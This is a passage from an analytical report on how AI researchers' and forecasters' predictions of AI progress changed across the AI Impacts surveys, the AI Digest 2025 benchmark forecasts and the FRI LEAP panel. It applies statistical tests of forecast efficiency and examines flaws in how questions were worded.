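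The survey's definition of feasibility strengthens the complaint, because it counts a task as feasible if a laboratory could get AI to do it within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT within six months of the start of the 2022 survey and GPT-4 within ten. Anything those systems could do was therefore already feasible when the respondents answered, and the correct forecast was zero years. Few respondents could have known this, since the systems were unreleased, but the question was about what laboratories could do, whether or not they had shown it.

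In fairness to the respondents, the full descriptions are demanding. An essay must earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The system must answer "any" factual question that someone could easily look up, and answer it better than an expert on the subject. Someone who had seen ChatGPT invent a reference could reasonably say in 2023 that it did not meet that standard. Levermore and Alexander disagreed about the essay even when they judged the same period.

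Still, the essay forecast changed surprisingly little. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and was soon writing many school essays, yet the average wait fell by only 1.2 years, about as much as if nothing unexpected had happened. Either the respondents had a high standard in mind, or many of them chose a wait that sounded reasonable without checking what existing systems could do.

Milestones like these distort the split in two ways. Suppose machines had already reached a milestone before 2022, but respondents said "three years away" in both rounds. Their predicted date would move later by the time between the surveys, and the milestone would count as evidence that AI had progressed less than expected, even though it would contain no information about progress after 2022.

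Suppose that respondents in mid-2022 expected a milestone in 2028, and a machine reached it in early 2023. By the second survey, AI systems had made at least the five and a half years of progress that the forecast required, while the experts had expected about 1.2 years of progress. They therefore foresaw at most 21% of it. But if the 2023 respondents overlooked the achievement or judged it more strictly, and said 2026, the revision would be only two years. The one-off-gain formula would then give a foreseen share of 37%, which is higher only because the respondents did not count the milestone as reached (own arithmetic).

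Both errors make the 54% for the average task too high as a measure of what experts foresaw. Dropping the milestones that machines had already reached would raise the figure further, because it would remove some of the largest surprises. For the ten that Levermore judged AI to have reached by February 2023, the average wait fell by 2.0 years, compared with 1.5 for the other 22 (own arithmetic). Most of the ten involve language, and respondents evidently noticed some of the change. A sounder correction would replace the second forecast with the date when a machine actually reached the milestone, but that would bring back all the disagreements about judging that affected the 2016 scores.

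Grace and colleagues don't try to settle which tasks were already feasible. They kept the whole 2016 list, which at least makes the rounds comparable. They treat the wide disagreement and the large effects of wording as signs of inaccuracy, and say the forecasts should be one source of evidence among several.

Their main defense is that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and its history unusually well. This is a reasonable argument for listening to the researchers, but it is weaker for milestones that machines had already reached, because averaging doesn't cancel a mistake that most of them share.

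## The 2024 survey and whether the revisions could have been predicted

Grace's team surveyed AI researchers for a fourth time in December 2024, fourteen months after the 2023 round. Portfolio reports that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2047 to 2042, and the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2116 to 2098.

The HLMI date has now moved earlier in all three rounds since 2016, which makes it harder to count the revisions as surprise. If respondents in 2023 had good reason to expect the next survey to give an earlier date, they should have given that date themselves. The five years would then partly measure how slowly researchers change their answers, and partly how much AI progress surprised them.

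### Who answered in 2024

The team wrote to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. It removed 472 of the 2,052 replies, nearly a quarter, because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In its FAQ, AI Impacts cites research suggesting that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, so the rate itself isn't alarming. The fall is a bigger concern because a change in who replies could shift the forecast date even if nobody changed their mind.

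A change in who responded would have to be very large to explain the whole revision, though. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI about a 41% chance by 2042, and the 2024 respondents gave it 50%. If opinions had stayed the same and the only difference was that a third of the people who would have replied in 2023 no longer did, that third would have had to give an average chance of about 23%, less than half the figure for everyone else (own arithmetic). A gap that wide seems unlikely, although a smaller one could account for a year or two of the revision.

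Researchers have suggested selection biases in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that the survey team has the opposite worry, that it reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies. A constant bias would mostly cancel out when comparing rounds, but this shortage has probably grown as those companies have published less. If their researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the published date would have moved earlier by more than five years had the mix of respondents stayed constant.

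Portfolio reports dates only for HLMI and FAOL. It leaves out the forecasts for narrow tasks, which were the best evidence in the previous round that respondents were reacting mainly to language models.

### Four dates and three revisions

The table applies the formulas for a one-off gain and a misjudged pace to the HLMI dates from all four rounds. Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059, which is what the team first reported. The figures in parentheses use the corrected date of 2060. All the shares are this report's own calculations.

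| Rounds | HLMI date | Time between rounds | Foreseen if one-off gain | Foreseen if pace misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2059 (2060) | 6.1 years | 75% (86%) | 96% (98%) |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2059 (2060) to 2047 | 14 months | 9% (8%) | 67% (65%) |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2047 to 2042 | 14 months | 19% | 78% |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the expected wait for HLMI was about eight years shorter than it had been six years earlier. Passing time accounts for six of those eight years, so judging by the first row, experts seem to have foreseen nearly all of the progress.

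But that row covers a long period, and surprises in opposite directions can cancel out. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave 2060 for human-level AI, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers when they combined both sets in the same way. The difference is tiny, but respondents may have been slightly disappointed by progress up to 2019 and slightly impressed afterward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the 2020 release of GPT-3 as an example of an event whose effect on experts can be captured by repeated surveys. Yet the HLMI date moved by two years at most between the rounds on either side of it. A change in the survey's design is unlikely to have hidden a bigger reaction, because both rounds used almost identical questions and drew on the same two conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

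The last two rows cover equal periods, so they are easier to compare. At the end of 2024, respondents were still moving the HLMI date earlier, but by less than half as much as in the previous period.

For FAOL, the foreseen share is 6% if the 2024 revision reflects a one-off gain and 80% if it reflects a misjudged pace. The second figure is close to the 78% for HLMI. As in the previous round, the flatter FAOL curve is a simpler explanation for this than experts having underestimated the pace by about a fifth. On the 2023 curves, raising the average probability by about nine percentage points moves the 50% date five years earlier for HLMI, while raising it by about eight moves the date 18 years earlier for FAOL.

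Drawing a straight line through the two milestones is also inconclusive. It gives a foreseen share of 52% for this interval, but the share would be about 200% if the HLMI date had been 2043 and 31% if it had been 2041 (own arithmetic).

### Why a sound forecast shouldn't drift

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and thinks the coming year is equally likely to be strong or weak for AI. They would raise the chance to 60% after a strong year and lower it to 20% after a weak one. These average to 40%, so their current forecast already accounts for both possibilities.

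If they thought a strong year was three times as likely as a weak one, on average they would expect to say 50% next year, so they would have no reason to say 40% today.

The same is true in the second year. A forecaster who has moved up to 60% might expect to move to either 80% or 40% next, again with equal odds. The first rise doesn't help predict the direction of the next change. Economists and statisticians call a sequence like this a martingale, meaning that the best prediction of its next value is its current value.

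A forecaster who reacts too slowly might go only half of the way after the strong year, from 40% to 50%, and then go from 50% to 60% a year later. Anyone who knew this habit could predict the second rise from the first. The arithmetic still includes the second rise in the surprising part, although the news behind it is a year old.

A run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that forecasters were slow to update, however. If a milestone will arrive in six years unless progress stalls, and the chance of a stall is 10% each year, a sound forecaster gives the milestone a 53% chance at the start, 59% after one year without a stall, 66% after two and 73% after three. The forecaster has a 73% chance of making all three upward revisions. The expected revision each year is still zero, because the small chance of a fall to zero offsets the likely small rise.

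Researchers who doubted in 2022 that AI could keep improving at the same rate might have raised their forecasts because it did. But the revisions are too large for this to be a good explanation of most of the change. For continued progress alone to raise the chance of HLMI by 2042 from 27% to 41%, the 2022 respondents would have had to see about a one in three chance that progress would stall within fourteen months (own arithmetic).

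All these examples use the probability of arrival by a fixed year, because a median date should usually drift a little later as long as the milestone has not been reached. Converting the survey dates into probabilities is therefore a better way to look for predictable drift. The table shows this report's own calculations for HLMI by 2042, made by drawing straight lines between the published points of each round's curve.

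| Round | Chance of HLMI by 2042 |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 29% |
| 2022 | 27% |
| 2023 | 41% |
| 2024 | 50% |

In this form, the forecasts no longer move steadily. The chance was two percentage points lower in 2022 than in 2016, even though the 50% date had moved earlier, because the date for a 10% chance had moved from 2025 to 2029. That difference is well within the method's error, so the chance probably changed little over those six years and then rose sharply twice.

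The dates for other milestones moved even less steadily. The FAOL date moved later between 2016 and 2022, then earlier in each of the next two rounds. The dates for some narrow tasks must also have changed direction. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had a later date in 2023 than in 2016, but only 11 of the full list of 32 had moved later since 2022. At least four of the 15 dates had therefore moved later between 2016 and 2022 but not between 2022 and 2023.

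### Do revisions predict revisions?

In "Forecasting Efficiency" (1987), the economist William Nordhaus turned the rule about drift into a test. He called a forecast strongly efficient if it makes the best use of all the information available at the time. Since nobody can list all of that information, he proposed a weaker standard that is easier to check. A forecast meets it if past revisions don't help predict later ones. Forecasters are reacting too slowly if a rise tends to follow a rise, and overreacting if a fall tends to follow a rise.

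The four HLMI dates give three revisions, of two, 12 and five years in that order, and so only two pairs of consecutive revisions. With so few pairs, the choice of method determines whether experts seem to have updated slowly or overreacted. If we assume that the average revision should be zero, as efficiency roughly requires, a line fitted to these pairs has a slope of 0.57, which suggests slow updating. If we estimate the average from the data, the slope is −0.7, which suggests overreaction (own arithmetic).

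The date moved earlier three times in a row, but this is only weak evidence that the revisions could have been predicted. If earlier and later moves were equally likely each time, it would happen with a probability of one in eight. One of the three moves was also so small that correcting the team's code halved it.

A convincing test would need far more rounds. If the true correlation between consecutive revisions were 0.4, a serious failure of efficiency, a researcher would need about 47 pairs of revisions for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take an annual survey almost half a century (own arithmetic). Adding the narrow tasks gives more pairs but little more independent evidence, because the same news about language models affected forecasts for many of the tasks at once.

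Sampling error can also hide slow updating, because it tends to make a small revision follow a large one. If the 2023 sample happened to give a date three years too early, the revision before it would look three years too large and the revision after it three years too small.

A researcher could avoid this problem by using the two randomly assigned forms of the question, calculating the earlier revision from one group and the later revision from the other, so that no single person's answer affects both. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, the combined forecast put HLMI 29 years away among people asked for years and 46 years away among people asked for probabilities. In 2023, the figures were 17 and 34. Both fell by 12 years, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the 2023 revision. The test would need the same two figures for 2024 and for many later rounds.

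### Do revisions predict errors?

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, in "Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process" (2015), compare each revision with the error that remains after it. They developed the method with economic forecasts such as those for inflation, where the true figure soon becomes known. Their regression is

outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast).

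A β of zero means that the size of the revision does not help predict the remaining error, while a positive β means that the forecasters revised in the right direction but not far enough.

The experts in the report's opening example moved a date from 2032 to 2029. If the capability arrives in 2026, the remaining error is three years, the same as the revision. The ratio of error to revision is then 1, and the experts moved half as far as they should have. If it arrives in 2029, the ratio is zero. If it arrives in 2031, the ratio is about −0.7, because the experts overreacted by two years. The regression's β summarizes this relationship across many milestones.

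The average forecast can have a positive β even if every expert reasons well. Suppose half of the experts in the example learn about a new training method immediately and forecast 2026, while the other half haven't heard of it and still forecast 2032. The average is 2029. By the next survey everyone has heard, and the average moves to 2026. An outsider who knew how news spreads could have predicted that move, even though each expert made good use of what they knew.

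This seems to describe AI realistically. Companies learn what their systems can do before they publish anything, and the rest of the field learns later. The survey reaches relatively few company researchers, so the published date could lag behind the evidence even if every respondent updated as soon as they heard it.

This regression can't include HLMI or FAOL until they are achieved. It could include the narrow tasks, but using only those that machines have already done would favor tasks achieved early and make the experts look more cautious than they were. A better approach is to choose a fixed date, such as the end of 2026, and use each respondent's curve to calculate the chance of each task being done by then. The outcome is 1 if machines have done the task by then and 0 if they haven't, so every task can be included.

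A researcher would need individual answers from at least two rounds and an agreed judgment on each outcome. Agreement would probably be harder to get, since Levermore disagreed with Zhang and colleagues even about Atari games. The researcher would also have only one wave of news to study. If language models kept improving faster than expected after 2023, most of the text tasks would show a positive β together, and the researcher could not tell whether respondents had updated too little on the old evidence or new evidence had arrived.

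### How much should beliefs move?

In "Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin use a different check, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

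The forecaster who starts at 40% and expects to go to 60% or 20% meets this standard. Either change is 0.2, so the movement is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Their uncertainty starts at 0.24. It stays at 0.24 if they go to 60% and drops to 0.16 if they go to 20%. The average is 0.20, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.04.

The slow forecaster makes the same change in two steps of ten points, so their movement is only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, for the same average fall in uncertainty. Too little movement is therefore a sign of slow updating. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% every year without becoming surer has too much movement, which is a sign of overreaction.

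In the surveys, the forecast chance of HLMI by 2042 went from 29% to 27%, then 41%, then 50%, which gives a movement of about 0.03. Uncertainty should on average have fallen by the amount of movement, but it rose from 0.21 to 0.25. Taken at face value, this is overreaction (own calculations).

But the result depends on the choice of year. The 2023 forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2110 at 80%. If the 2024 respondents raised it to 83%, movement would be 0.001 and uncertainty would fall by 0.019, which would look like slow updating. In a single series, a rise always counts as too much movement if it starts below 50% and too little if it starts above 50%. The comparison is informative only across many forecasts, where some of the news is good and some is bad.

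Averaging over respondents also causes problems for this test. Many FAOL answers are close to 0% or 100%, so the average can be 50%, which the test treats as maximum uncertainty, even when few respondents are uncertain. If two people change their answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, the average doesn't move. Augenblick and Rabin's method also requires probabilities from the same person about the same event at several times, but each round of the survey uses a new sample.

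### Slow updating or new surprises

Two different accounts fit the HLMI dates published since 2022. In the first, ChatGPT and the other systems of that period were the only important news, and they justified moving the date from 2060 to 2039. If each round of respondents closed about 62% of the remaining gap, the surveys would give 2047 and then 2042, which are the published dates. The five-year revision would then be a delayed reaction to old news, and nothing that happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys would have surprised anyone.

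Alternatively, respondents in 2023 may have reacted fully to what they knew, and AI progress over the next fourteen months may have surprised them again, shifting their forecasts by about five years. This explanation fits the dates just as well, as would many combinations of the two.

Respondents may update slowly, partly because most of them don't spend much time on forecasting. In 2023, only about one in ten told AI Impacts that they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also links to earlier surveys in its invitations, so some respondents may look up the previous date and stay close to it. However, AI Impacts mentions the links while discussing a different bias and doesn't report how many people follow them.

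However, slow updating can't easily explain the biggest revision. By August 2022, the HLMI date had moved only once, by two years over six years, which gave no hint that it was about to move by more than a decade. That revision accounts for about two thirds of the movement since 2016. Respondents in summer 2022 may still have been catching up with GPT-3, but the survey results showed almost no sign of it. At most, past revisions could have helped to predict the five-year revision that came after the biggest one.

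If no further news arrived, the date in the next round would move from 2042 to about 2040 if respondents update slowly, but stay roughly the same if they update fully. Even without further news, that two-year difference would be hard to detect, because with a thousand usable answers per round, sampling error alone could move the result by about three years in either direction (own arithmetic). There has also been plenty of news since the 2024 survey, whose results the team published 21 months after collecting them. A reader who now expects the next survey to give an earlier date may therefore know about systems that the respondents had never seen.

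## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026: one-year test scores and repeated panels

It will take years to learn whether 2042 was a good date for HLMI, but a forecast of next December's best test score can be checked in a year. While Grace's team was running its 2024 survey, another group of forecasters was predicting test scores a year ahead.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and the organizers advertised it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. After filtering the data, they had forecasts from 421 people about what AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025.

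AI Digest's respondents were not a sample of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less, so about 15% of all respondents had more (own arithmetic). Half expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years earlier than Grace's respondents did that winter, although AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, an easier standard. Three quarters put the chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%. They were probably the group most likely to foresee fast progress in 2025.

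### Five tests, one year later

The survey asked forecasters to predict the best score on five tests. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, on which the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The foreseen shares in the table are this report's own calculations from the median forecasts.

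| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Foreseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Forecasters foresaw 84% of the total gain on the four tests scored in percentages, predicting 133.5 points against an actual 159.7. Measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points changes the share somewhat for SWE-bench Verified, to 144%, and very little for the others. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the shares for the language tests ranged from 13% to 56%. The improvement since then is large, but the 2021 forecasters were generalists and these were enthusiasts, so it doesn't show that any particular group learned to forecast better.

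Two of the starting scores were out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1. Measured from 45%, the forecasters foresaw only 46% of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose to 62% during December, and starting from that score raises the share foreseen to 138%. The two corrections nearly cancel, and the share for the four tests together becomes 82% (own arithmetic).

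The results have problems too. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. The Cybench figure covers 39 of the 40 tasks, as Ajeya Cotra notes in a review of her own forecasts. The OSWorld result is the most doubtful. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests. Epoch AI also first reported the result as 66.3%, which would make the share 85%.

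Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would bring scrutiny. Others thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't look at the trend. Neither mistake is about how quickly AI was improving, so the error in the Cybench forecasts may have more to do with how people forecast than with surprising progress in 2025.

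Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five tests, about 81% of these ranges contained it (own arithmetic), from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is very good calibration, and much better than in the first year of the 2021 contest. But only about a third of respondents gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

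Forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who multiplied that by three, the top of the range many respondents used, would still have reached only $19.2 billion.

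AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for HLMI was 2030. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the test scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. People who expect similar scores next year can still differ by decades on when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Success over one year therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's date, or to conclude, as one might "naively", that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030.

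### What o3 did to the forecasts

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved around a quarter of FrontierMath. The best score until then had been 2%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it.

According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% came within a point of the result because the survey combined a group whose forecasts were far too low with a larger group whose forecasts were somewhat too high.

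The 98% in the table is therefore misleading. The earlier group expected a gain of about nine points by the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the actual gain, and o3 passed their forecast before 2025 began. The later group started from 24% and expected about 27 more points, but the actual rise was 17 (own arithmetic). Based on the earlier respondents alone, the FrontierMath forecast would have been the least accurate of the five tests.

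The forecast rose by about 40 points after the news, when a rise of 30 would have been right. This is a mild overreaction by the measure in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression, with a ratio of remaining error to revision of about −0.25. In the surveys of AI researchers, the concern was the opposite, that respondents take years to absorb news. One test in one month can't settle whether overreaction or slow updating is more common, but these forecasters did not take years to respond.

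Some of the apparent overreaction comes from a difference in measurement. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, whereas the result came from Epoch AI's evaluations, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who added a sensible amount of progress to OpenAI's figure would have been about five points too high because of this difference alone. Epoch AI's reviewer also admits overreacting to o3, and as late as May 2025 expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%.

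The two groups were also made up of different people, and some who filled in the survey in January may have done so because of the excitement about o3. People who expected HLMI before 2030 gave higher FrontierMath forecasts than the others, so a few more of them in the second group would have raised its median. This is unlikely to explain much of the 40-point gap. Cotra forecast about a week before the announcement and finished third overall. She was too optimistic on every test except FrontierMath, where her forecast was too low.

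The later forecasters also had an advantage in the final ranking. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came eighth among the 138 early forecasters but 41st overall, so only eight of the top 41 had answered before o3 was announced. If timing had made no difference, about 14 of them would have been early forecasters (own arithmetic). A fair comparison of two forecasters' accuracy in this survey therefore has to account for whether each answered before or after the announcement.

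### A panel that answers again

A matched panel is better suited to studying the effect of news. FRI, which also ran the 2022 tournament, started one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. According to a summary of FRI's launch post, the panel will run for three years and has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The experts seem to take the surveys seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey over the first three rounds, which FRI calls waves.

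The questions are new in most waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, held from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and includes the first repeated question. That question concerns the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

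Panelists assign a probability to each level that AI might have reached by 2040, and FRI calculates each panelist's expected level by averaging the levels, weighted by those probabilities. A panelist who gives levels 7 and 9 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 8.

FRI matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the date is fixed at 2040, all of this movement counts as surprise or noise rather than expected change.

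A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to each expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, but some individuals changed their forecasts by much more. About 15% of the matched panelists raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% lowered it by more than one. That is roughly 40 people against 29, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five (own arithmetic). Many of these people probably gave a different answer because the question is hard, not because they learned something in nine months that would justify a change from "electricity" to "agriculture".

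Forecasters' top choices changed more clearly. The share of matched experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% in the first wave to 53% in the eighth. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by 2026 they too most often chose "technology of the century".

The panel might revise its forecasts on this scale only slightly even if AI systems improved much more or less than it expected. The levels describe effects on society, which depend on how quickly firms adopt AI and what governments allow, as well as on what the systems can do. Even a panelist who thinks only about capability might barely change a forecast for 2040 after a surprising year, because progress could slow down or speed up in the remaining 14 years. FRI also didn't ask what level AI had already reached, and calculating a foreseen share requires that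 starting point.

### The time horizon forecast

The same wave included a question much closer to capability, about a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organization that tests AI models, takes a set of software tasks and first finds out how long skilled people need for each. It then has a model attempt them. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, if p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t,

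ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · ln(h / t).

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% makes the left side ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The hours measure how long a task takes a human, and a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

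When the wave opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

The experts had therefore expected a gain of 1.9 hours over a little more than eight months, but 1.6 hours of it, or 84%, appeared within 18 days (own arithmetic). Measured in doublings, the share was 89%. Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes was still below the experts' median of 3.4 hours. But unless METR revises its measurements, that median will prove too low if any model beats Mythos by more than about 10% before the end of December.

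Part of the jump may again reflect an out-of-date starting score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR can take some time to measure a model after its release and skips some models altogether. The panelists started from the best published figure, which may not have reflected the best model that existed. As with Minerva in 2022, the jump also depends heavily on the date of a single result. Panelists who answered in the last three days of the wave could have seen the new figure.

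The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time, or one doubling about every seven months (own arithmetic). This matches the trend for 2019–2025 in *The economic alignment problem*, so the forecast for 2026 was close to a continuation of the long-run trend.

The experts' longer-range forecast implies slower progress. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2030 or earlier. If task length doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, a model would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in the middle of 2030 would mean one doubling in nearly three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, and the public's date of 2037 implies a much more extreme one.

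The experts might expect such a slowdown, since longer tasks could be harder in ways that the trend so far doesn't show. It seems at least as likely that they answered one question by extending a trend and the other by picking a year that sounded reasonable, as many respondents to the 2016 survey appear to have done with their ten-year answers. If so, they should move the 2030 date much earlier in response to the Mythos result when FRI asks again.

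### Other LEAP forecasts that events have tested

AI reached the forecast score sooner on a coding question from the fourth wave. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

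A reader's comment on the post makes the result look less dramatic. The set contained only 15 problems. When panelists answered, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. From a starting score of one in 15, the experts foresaw at most about 27% of the gain, and that share will fall if a later model solves more (own arithmetic). But a model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 by luck about one time in 20, and testing several models on several problem sets makes such a result more likely. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the claim that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks depends on four extra problems.

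In the fifth wave, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, the company that selects superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's summary made the superforecasters' answers sound more "bullish" than the full report does. In July 2026, FRI published a report claiming that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters, but not everyone agrees that they have.

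Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes what the scores on prediction-market questions mean. Each forecaster on those questions receives the current market price. As of August 11, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than that price, and after allowing for the number of tests, none had reliably beaten it. An AI system can equal the superforecasters' median on these questions by staying near a price that others have set. Deciding whether that counts as matching human forecasters takes the same kind of judgment that made the 2016 milestones hard to score.

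The later waves add little evidence about how experts revised their forecasts. In the eighth, FRI also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. FRI's post gives no earlier answers for comparison, so despite its title, it doesn't show whether anyone's timeline has changed. The ninth wave covered catastrophic and other major risks, and the tenth, held from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered benefits such as longer lives.

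### What "23% rapid" meant

LEAP's most quoted early result did not mean what readers thought. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. FRI then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of the slow one.

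FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is almost certain to win.

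The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far an expert's probability of rapid progress could be from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the expected share, so the expert's best answer is 36%, even though their probability is 23%. The two numbers agree if the expert trusts the whole panel to judge correctly.

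Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and one participating superforecaster admitted misreading it. The published 23% probably combines answers from panelists who understood the question differently, and nobody can now separate those answers.

FRI accepted the point about wording, and by early December 2025 it had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that it can be scored in 2030, whereas people would dispute the outcome of a bare question about "rapid progress". That is an advantage, and titotal's proposed remedy keeps it by asking for the plain probability first and the panel's verdict separately.

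Bouchard also thinks that even the slow scenario is close to AGI, and that offering it as the minimum pushes respondents toward higher forecasts. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that a panelist who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025. People who disagree that much about the present can choose the same scenario for 2030 while expecting very different amounts of progress.

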